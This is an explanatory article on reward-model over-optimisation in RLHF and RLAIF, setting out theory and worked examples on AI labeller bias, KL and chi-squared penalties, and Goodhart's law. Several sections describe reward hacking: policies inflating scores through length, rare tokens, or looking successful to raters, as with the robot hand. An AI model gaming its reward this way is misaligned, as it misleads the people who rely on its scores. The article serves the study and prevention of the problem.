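# Reward-model over-optimisation when the preference data is AI-generated

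## Reward models, AI-generated comparisons and the meaning of over-optimisation

Reward-model over-optimisation is a failure in training language models by reinforcement learning. The model's score on an automatic measure of answer quality keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving or begun to get worse. The problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. It also arises in a newer technique, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model makes judgements that people used to make.

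Both techniques are used because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. People can, however, pick the better of two replies, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this is often much easier than writing an ideal reply from scratch. Developers therefore collect these choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human comparison at about a dollar or more in 2026 and that of an AI-generated one at less than a cent, so a team can get at least a hundred times as many AI labels for the same budget. Whether the extra labels protect against over-optimisation depends on what is wrong with the reward.

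### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Developers make two copies of it, freeze one as the reference policy, and train the other.

Engineers first sample two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks whether reading in dim light damages the eyes. One answer is correct and two sentences long, and the other fills a page, sounds very confident and is partly wrong. A labeller picks the better answer, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one row of the dataset. Engineers train the reward model on many thousands of these rows. They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small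 layer that outputs a single number.

The link between choices and numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that the labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 for one in which it trails by 2, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores,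 adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The formula is also the same whether a person or an AI made the choices.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this process can carry the policy a long way from the text on which the reward model learned its scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and they measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

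KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)], summed over all answers y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference policy gives equally often, and the trained policy gives the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if training had changed nothing, and 0.69 if the trained policy always gave the first answer. The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare answer common. If the reference policy gave the first answer once in a hundred times and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Researchers often call this the "KL distance", but the term is imprecise because the value depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the 90% example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. Real prompts have far too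 many possible answers to compute the full sum, so practitioners sample answers from the trained policy and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

The full objective is then to find the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the number β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey: the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the two-answer example, suppose the first answer leads by 1 on the reward model. With β = 1 the best policy gives it 73% of the time, exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula has the labeller preferring it. With β = 0.5 the share is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.99%. A mild preference has become a near-certainty. If that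 lead of 1 was a mistake of the reward model, the mistake now decides almost every answer.

Three procedures for pursuing reward recur in the experiments:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers and makes those that scored better than expected more likely. It limits the size of each update, and it needs a further large network, the value model, to estimate what score to expect.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dispenses with the value model. It draws several answers to the same prompt and rates each against the others in the group.
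- Best-of-n involves no training at all. It draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of answers a user receives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the size of this shift as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The shift is 0.64 nats when keeping the best of 4 answers, 1.8 for the best of 16, and only 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

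### Making comparisons without people

The most direct substitute for a human labeller is a language model with instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote sixteen principles about avoiding harm and drew one at random for each pair of answers. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They presented the conversation, the principle and the two answers to the model as a multiple-choice question, and used the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. A close call could therefore be recorded as 60–40, whereas a human choice would have been recorded as a full preference for one answer. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI-generated comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

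Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, obtained labels in much the same way and found that the order of the two answers, which is unrelated to their quality, could sway the choice, especially with smaller labellers. They therefore presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which addresses one bias whose form was known in advance.

A cheaper method ranks answers without judging them. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that larger models with more and better example conversations in their prompts give better answers. They ranked five configurations of models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then applied that one ranking to the answers for 10,000 prompts. The answer from the best-prompted 30-billion-parameter model was therefore always ranked first, regardless of its content.

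Kim and colleagues concede that the assumption is often wrong, and found that the resulting noise made reward-model training unstable, so they filtered the comparisons in two ways. The first filter removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen answer was suspiciously short. Longer answers did tend to be better, but a dataset in which the longer answer always won would have taught the reward model to score length, so they set the threshold to keep some pairs in which the shorter answer won. The second filter kept a pair only if a separate reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, ranked the answers the same way as the rule. This filter reintroduces human preferences of a kind, since the StackExchange pairs reflect users' votes. They trained the final reward model on about 13,000 comparisons.

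The third method concerns which answers to pair. Developers draw n answers to a prompt, find the best, and set it against either the worst of the batch or a random other member. Someone or something must still identify the best one; it may be a person, a reward model or an AI judge, so the method counts as AI-generated only when the picker is an AI. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs. Their cleanest case draws the rejected answer independently from the same base distribution. There the ideal reward for an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt,

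ln [probability of the answer as the best of n / probability of the answer in a single draw].

They proved that this reward ranks answers exactly as the picker would, but it does not preserve how much better the picker considers one answer than another. When no single answer is very likely, the expression is roughly (n − 1) × ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of answers that rank below the one in question. The gap between a top answer and a middling one is then about 2.1 with n = 4 and 10.4 with n = 16. In this ideal case, raising n from 4 to 16 makes a fixed β restrain the policy only one-fifth as strongly, even though the underlying preferences are the same.

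In the versions that developers use, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same batch and the better one always wins. Widening any gap then always lowers the loss, so the formula has no finite best fit and the result depends on limits built into the reward model. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues showed that the learned gaps approach those of the independent case as n grows. The drawback of a large n is that the chosen answers cluster at the top of the range and the dataset contains few comparisons among middling answers, which provides little evidence about how to order them.

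### A reward model or a judge

Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's labels. The smaller model alone then scores answers during reinforcement learning. It was trained on answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning began. As training proceeds, the policy's answers look less like those, and the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". Developers can label fresh answers and retrain the reward model, but that takes time.

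The alternative is to keep the labeller and drop the reward model. In what Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, a language model acting as an AI judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so an even split between 7 and 8 counts as 7.5. This score is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because the policy is trained directly on the judge's scores, there is no separate reward model to become outdated as the policy changes.

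A policy trained against a reward model can exploit the model's errors in imitating the AI labeller, and so earn reward for responses the labeller would never have endorsed. If an AI judge scores the responses itself, the policy can exploit only the judge's own weaknesses, but it has direct access to all of them. Using a judge also changes the task from comparing pairs to scoring single responses, and a model that compares pairs sensibly may still give erratic marks out of ten.

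### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

The proxy score is the score that the policy trains to raise, whether it comes from a reward model or a judge. To check whether training has helped, researchers also measure a gold score, which comes from whatever they treat as the truth. When the two scores are plotted against training steps or KL divergence, they typically rise together at first. The gold score then peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Over-optimisation is the stretch after that peak, and the proxy score alone does not show it.

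Reward hacking describes how a policy becomes over-optimised, by gaining score through errors in the reward. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and repeated rare words or fragments that raise the score through an accident of reward-model training. A policy can do some of this while its answers are still improving overall, so a hack does not by itself show that a run has passed the peak.

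Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two by what is being measured. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it scores well on them and poorly on new data by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the policy's reward-model score improves on new prompts as well as old ones, but that score does not quite match the intended goal.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a regularity found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from the 1990s. Goodhart's original version fits reward models rather well. In the data that labellers see, longer answers may well be better on average, and a reward model that scores longer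 answers higher will predict the labellers' choices accurately. That regularity held among answers that had not been lengthened to raise their scores. Once a policy trains against the score, it produces answers of lengths that the labellers never saw, and the link between length and quality breaks down.

Lambert reproduces the curves from a run at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained the policy against the first model and used the second as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Both halves came from the same pool of labels, so a disagreement between the models could show only where one of them had failed to learn the labellers' preferences. Both models would have learned any fault in the preferences themselves, and it would have raised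 both curves together.

### Fitting error and labeller error

That blind spot is the reason for splitting the error of a reward model in two. Write h for the reward that people would assign to an answer, a for the reward implied by the AI labeller's choices, and r for the reward model's score. Then

h − r = (h − a) + (a − r).

The first bracket is labeller error, the difference between the AI labeller's preferences and people's. The second is fitting error, the difference between the reward model and the AI labeller it was trained to predict. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the equation makes sense only if h, a and r are measured from the same zero, or if each stands for the difference between two answers' scores.

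As an example with invented numbers, suppose people would score the long, confident answer about dim light 1.0. The AI labeller overvalues thoroughness, so its labels imply a score of 1.8. The reward model has learned an exaggerated form of this bias and gives 2.5. Labeller error is −0.8 and fitting error is −0.7, so the reward model overrates the answer by 1.5. Ten times as many AI labels might bring the reward model's score down to 1.8, but no number of them will bring it to 1.0, because each new label carries the same bias. The two errors can also have opposite signs. If the reward model had started at 1.2, close to the human score by luck, better fitting would have raised its score to 1.8 and made it less accurate.

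Gao and colleagues also distinguish a mismatch between the reward model and the labels from a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Liu and colleagues' survey uses a single error term to separate the learned reward from the true one, and treats RLAIF separately, as the replacement of human comparison probabilities with an AI's. Combining the error term with that replacement gives the equation above. Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is "low-noise and high-bias", is consistent with this. A larger dataset averages out noise but not bias. Lambert offers the rule as working experience, and only measurement can determine how large the bias is in a given task.

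More labels reduce only the part of the fitting error that comes from having too few comparisons. Some error remains if the reward model is too small or too simple to represent the labeller's preferences, and some remains in regions of text where the dataset has no comparisons, which the policy may reach during training. If a judge is used directly as the reward, a and r are the same, so there is no fitting error and all of the error is labeller error.

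The standard measure of labeller error is the rate of agreement with human choices. Lee and colleagues convert each AI label into a choice of one answer and count how often it matches the human choice on the same pair. This rate is an average over the pairs in a dataset, but training steers the policy towards the answers that score highest. A labeller that agrees with people on most ordinary pairs can therefore still be badly wrong about the few kinds of answer the policy will learn to produce.

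Human choices are an imperfect standard too. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so h is already some kind of average. They can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Labeller error, as defined here, compares the AI labeller only with people, so it does not count people's own mistakes.

Researchers use "synthetic" for two different arrangements, which obscures the distinction between labeller error and fitting error. Gao and colleagues call their comparisons synthetic because a large reward model supplied them in place of people, and they defined that model's scores as the truth. Labeller error is therefore zero by construction, and any over-optimisation must come from fitting error. Kim and colleagues also call their feedback synthetic, but they use the rule about larger models only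 as a substitute for human judgment. People remain the standard, and they compared the finished model's answers with those of its rivals, so both errors are present. A result from the first arrangement, such as the finding that more labels delay the peak, applies to the second only to the extent that fitting error causes the over-optimisation. The source of a study's gold score shows which arrangement it used. If researchers train a policy on one model's labels and then use the same model to grade the result, they have made that model the truth by definition, and its labeller error cannot show up in their curves.

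## What theory predicts about optimising an imperfect reward model

Some errors in a reward model only reduce how much optimisation improves the answers, while others make the answers worse once training has gone far enough. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the errors are related to answer quality, and on how large they become among answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

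### Noise unrelated to quality

The mildest error is random noise. Let X be the true reward of an answer and Z an error, both normally distributed over the reference policy's answers and independent of each other, and let the proxy score be X + Z. Gao and colleagues derive the expected true reward of an answer whose proxy score is s:

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

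Suppose both averages are zero, the true reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The true reward then accounts for 1/1.25 of the proxy's variance, so 80% of any gain in proxy score is real and the rest is noise. Keeping the answer with the highest proxy score out of 16 gives an average proxy score of 1.97 and an average true reward of 1.58. Keeping the best of 1,000 gives 3.62 and 2.90.

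The proxy score overstates the true reward by a growing amount, but the true reward never falls, because a positive fraction of the proxy gain is always real. With a noise variance of 4, only 20% of the gain would be real, but more optimisation would still raise the true reward. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds when the noise is small and bounded instead of normal. Their gold scores did fall, so they concluded that the noise in their experiments had some other distribution or that a different kind of error was involved.

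Both fitting error and labeller error can be mild, removing part of the gain from optimisation without causing a decline. For example, an AI labeller's preference for a trait unrelated to quality, such as British spelling, acts roughly like noise.

Gao and colleagues expect a similar result when a trait accompanies quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative. For quality to decline, the harm from optimisation has to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point.

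### A labeller that overvalues length

Gao and colleagues attribute the declines they measured mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In other experiments, for instance, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A simple mathematical model illustrates how an AI labeller could produce the same decline even if the reward model fitted its labels perfectly. The numbers in it are chosen only to keep the algebra short.

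Let l be the length of an answer, scaled so that it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. People's reward is h = 2l − l², which rises with length until l = 1, one standard deviation above the mean, and then falls at an increasing rate. The AI labeller's reward is a = 2l, which always rises with length. Assume that the reward model has learned the labeller's reward perfectly, so the fitting error is zero and the labeller error is −l².

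This labeller looks good on the reference policy's answers, where its reward has a correlation of 0.82 with people's. It disagrees with people about a pair only when the two answers' scaled lengths add up to more than 2, so if people always choose the answer with the higher reward under their own reward function, they agree with it on 92% of pairs.

The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(2l/β), then normalises. Because l is normally distributed under the reference policy, this moves its mean from 0 to m = 2/β and leaves its variance at 1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is m²/2. The AI labeller's average reward rises by 2m, while people's average reward changes by 2m − m².

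| β | Mean length m | KL (nats) | Change in AI labeller's reward | Change in people's reward | Agreement on pairs from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +1 | +0.75 | 76% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +2 | +1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +4 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 4.5 | +6 | −3 | 0.2% |

The reward under human preferences peaks at a KL divergence of 0.5 and returns to its starting value at 2. Beyond 2, the policy is worse than it was before training, while the proxy score keeps rising. As a function of √KL, the human reward has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n results. The last column shows why an agreement rate measured before training can be misleading. The labeller applies the same rule throughout, but the pairs it compares change during training, and by the time human reward peaks, it agrees with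 people no more often than chance.

More AI labels would not change the numbers in the table, since the reward model already matches the labeller exactly. More labels would help if the labeller shared people's preferences and the reward model had missed the bend in the curve because it had too few comparisons. About 8% of ordinary pairs contain evidence against the rule that longer is better, or about 8 pairs in a dataset of 100 and 8,000 in a dataset of 100,000. A flexible enough reward model would learn the bend from the larger dataset. The best policy would then have a mean length of 2/(2 + β), which never exceeds 1, and people's reward would not decline at any β.

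### How much further comparisons can take a policy

If fitting error is the problem, the value of extra labels can be quantified. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons and KL budget.

In their model there is a large stock of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset records which answer won in each of M pairs, and whoever picked the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. The reference policy also chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. The trained policy may use the dataset in any way at all, provided that its KL divergence from the reference policy averages at most K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

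σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula comes from a standard inequality of information theory. For any function f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution, K, plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Here the old distribution is the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the reference policy's average, with t > 0. If rewards under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain in average reward by K/t + tσ²/2, and minimising this over t gives σ√(2K).

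The other half of the bound comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The dataset contains no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of any other answer is just the mean. At best, the policy picks the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that draw is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

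With σ = p = 1, the data limit is about 4.9 at 100,000 comparisons and 5.4 at a million, so ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by 9%. Setting p to 1 is generous, because it assumes every answer suits every prompt. With p = 0.001, the limits are 3.3 and 3.9. With p = 1, drift beyond a KL divergence of 12.2 nats brings no further gain with 100,000 comparisons, and the threshold rises to 14.5 nats with a million.

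Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this upper bound. Their construction takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair and ranks them. When the KL budget and the number of relevant comparisons are both large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, though it may take more comparisons for this rate to appear.

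The result limits how high gold reward can peak but does not describe the decline afterwards. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Any gain on this proxy is an equal gain in expected gold reward, so optimising beyond the limit is useless but harmless. Gold reward declines only if the reward model systematically overrates some answers, as fitted neural networks do.

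They tested the predicted growth using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold standard. A smaller chat model wrote answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

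For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The data therefore rule out steady returns to labelling. The difference between √(ln M) and ln M is much less clear. A curve in ln M explained 99.0% for the same model and did slightly better when the labels were noisy, but √(ln M) predicted significantly better for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues obtained similar fits when they reweighted the sampled answers by e^(score/β), as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer without gold scores could not do.

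The 70-billion-parameter model supplied both the labels and the gold scores, and the theory also assumes that the labels come from the gold reward. The law therefore does not account for labeller error. When an AI labeller differs from people, the law limits only the gain on the AI labeller's reward. In the length example, that reward has a standard deviation of 2, and its gain of 2m equals σ√(2K) exactly. At every stage the policy therefore gains as much on the AI labeller's reward as the KL budget permits, yet over the same range people's reward rises, peaks and falls below its starting point.

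### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the length example, a strong enough KL penalty would have prevented the harm. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a very small KL divergence guarantees almost nothing when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx).

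Suppose the chance of a proxy score above x is 1/x³ for large x. About one answer in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A policy can make such answers a thousandth of its output and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from sampling two answers and keeping the better one. The other 999 answers in every thousand are no different, so the true reward hardly changes. If the scores had a standard normal distribution instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000 nats.

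Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget exceeds the target. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's average true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the budget shrinks. They prove a similar result for a procedure that accepts only answers above a score threshold, so the weakness is not limited to the KL penalty.

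These theorems show that bad policies with high scores exist, but training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. A bounded reward rules the problem out. Lee and colleagues describe using an AI judge's ratings directly as the reward, which is bounded because the ratings are rescaled to between −1 and 1. A judge with bounded scores can still give top marks to bad answers.

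Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, which came from an RLAIF project. Scores for random strings of tokens (the units of text that language models process) looked roughly normal on the small model and were ambiguous on Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model also looked roughly normal. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

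Light-tailed errors alone do not rule out over-optimisation either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the expected true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed declines, and Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors depend on quality. The length example fits this explanation because its error is light-tailed but depends on the same quantity as people's reward.

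Errors in a reward model can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. Scores for answers within one standard deviation of the average have random errors with a variance of 4, and all other scores are exact. High scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that were lucky. If a developer keeps only answers that score above 1, their average true reward is 0.74, but raising the threshold to 4 lowers it to 0.32. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches 0 as the threshold keeps rising. With their numbers it actually approaches 1, because the better mediocre answers need less luck to pass, but the fall from 0.74 to 0.32 still supports their point that it is not enough for errors to be unbiased.

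### Small average error, large loss

A reward model's average error on the reference policy's answers has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because it can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong about a few rare answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model gives the top score to a worthless answer that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 answers. If the model scores every other answer correctly, its mean squared error is 0.0001. A policy that always gives the worthless answer gets a perfect proxy score and a true reward of zero.

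Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large the loss can be. They measure it as regret, the true reward of a good comparison policy π* minus that of the policy the method produces. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and let C be the coverage coefficient of π*, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π*. If π* always gives the same answer, and the reference policy gives that answer with probability q, then C = 1/q. A large C means that the reference policy rarely produces the answers that π* gives.

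For any method, there is provably a true reward and a reward model with root-mean-square error ε for which the regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the regret is at least 0.25 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. More computation cannot remove this regret, because the reward model lacks the information needed to avoid it.

Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. A larger n makes the batch more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Regret from overrated answers can grow as √(nε²). In the worst case, the error is concentrated on answers that turn up about once in n draws. For example, if a reward model overrates 1% of answers by 0.1, then ε is 0.01, and a batch of 100 will usually contain at least one of them.

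The best n is therefore an intermediate value. Even with that n, the regret can be of order ε^(2/3), compared with order ε for the best possible method. If ε = 0.001 and constants are ignored, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001. Best-of-n does achieve order ε under the stricter condition that no answer is much more probable under the good policy than under the reference policy. A developer would still need to know the right n, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

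This holds wherever the error comes from. If the true reward is defined by human preferences, ε includes both the reward model's fitting error and the AI labeller's error.

### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error on the answers of any policy π is at most √(Cε²), where C is now the coverage coefficient of π. Penalising C therefore limits this error, which makes it a possible remedy for over-optimisation. Apart from constants, C is the same as the chi-squared divergence, defined here as (C − 1)/2.

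The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratios. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats, whereas C is 10,000. With reward scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to e^10, or about 22,000. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same β, the factor is at most 11.

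Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer with a reward of 0.5. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset, and otherwise gives a bad answer with a reward of 0. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but only the data could show which is which.

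With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison. The reward model may then rank the two in the wrong order. If it does, the best KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.26. The chi-squared policy gives that answer 3% of the time and gets 0.48. A better choice of β raises the KL-penalised policy's average true reward to about 0.42, and the chi-squared policy's can reach 0.49.

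The principle behind this is pessimism: where the data leave the reward uncertain, assume that it is low. Greedy methods need data that cover every policy they might end up with. A pessimistic method needs data that cover only the good policy it has to match. (Ensembles of reward models, which treat disagreement among the models as uncertainty, are another way to be pessimistic.)

Huang and colleagues built the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO compares answers through the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, and the new method, χPO, adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. Their regret bound for χPO shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C belongs to the comparison policy. It relies on several assumptions:

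- The labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some bounded reward.
- Both answers in each pair come from the reference policy.
- The class of policies under training contains the ideal penalised policy, and its members imply bounded rewards.
- The developer sets β to suit the comparison policy's coverage, which is usually unknown.

The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, so it is very loose when R is large. It also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences come from underlying scores. A labeller may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, which allow such cycles, no method can succeed with data that cover only the good policy.

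In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8% after one pass through the data at a common setting of β. With β ten times smaller, which weakens the penalty, and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%, so the form of the penalty mattered more when the penalty was weaker.

In the 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues apply pessimism without training the policy. Their method draws a batch of answers and uses their scores to set a cut-off. It then draws a second batch and accepts an answer with a probability proportional to its margin above the cut-off, whereas best-of-n takes the highest scorer. They prove that this reaches the best possible rate of regret when β suits C and ε. They also prove that, for any fixed β, performance never drops below a set level as the batch grows, though it can still decline towards that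 level from a lucky high point.

For AI-generated comparisons, the important condition is that ε is small when measured against people's reward. Huang and colleagues' 2024 analysis meets it by assuming that the comparisons reflect the true reward, while the 2025 paper takes ε as given. A biased AI labeller violates that assumption and sets a minimum for ε. In the length example, a chi-squared penalty would raise people's reward by as much as 1.5 at a β near 1. The gain would shrink as β fell and become negative below about 0.05, although this β is not directly comparable with those in the table because the two penalties apply to different quantities. The decline is later and more gradual than with the penalty used in the table, but it still happens because long answers are common enough in the reference policy for the chi-squared penalty to allow many of them.

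### Proxies that correlate with the truth

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, a condition that a biased labeller can meet. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. This is a stricter standard than over-optimisation, which begins once the true reward passes its peak. In the length example, over-optimisation begins at a KL divergence of 0.5 and reward hacking begins at 2.

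Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is C − 1, without the factor of a half, and the two σ's are standard deviations under the reference policy. Whenever the bracket is positive, the policy has improved by the true measure, whatever the source of the proxy's errors. With the length example's correlation of 0.82, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.73 at a KL divergence of 0.5, where the actual gain is 1. The guarantee ends at a KL divergence of about 0.95, while the actual gain doesn't fall to zero until 2. A developer who knew the correlation could therefore have stopped optimising in time without knowing anything about length.

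Measuring that correlation requires comparing the proxy scores with people's judgements of a sample of the reference policy's answers. AI labels cannot replace these judgements, because the correlation between the proxy scores and the AI labeller's own scores would measure only fitting error, and would be 1 in the length example.

The guarantee also weakens very fast as the policy drifts, because C is at least e^KL. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, C is at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy score would have to rise by more than 21 standard deviations for the bracket to be positive, but a normally distributed proxy can rise by at most 4.5 standard deviations at that divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the theorem does not ensure that any policy has a positive bracket.

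They also argue that, in longer tasks, a penalty should apply to the situations a policy brings about as well as to its individual choices. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in every decision, yet moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot trained on single replies, but they differ in multi-turn conversations and in tasks where the model uses tools.

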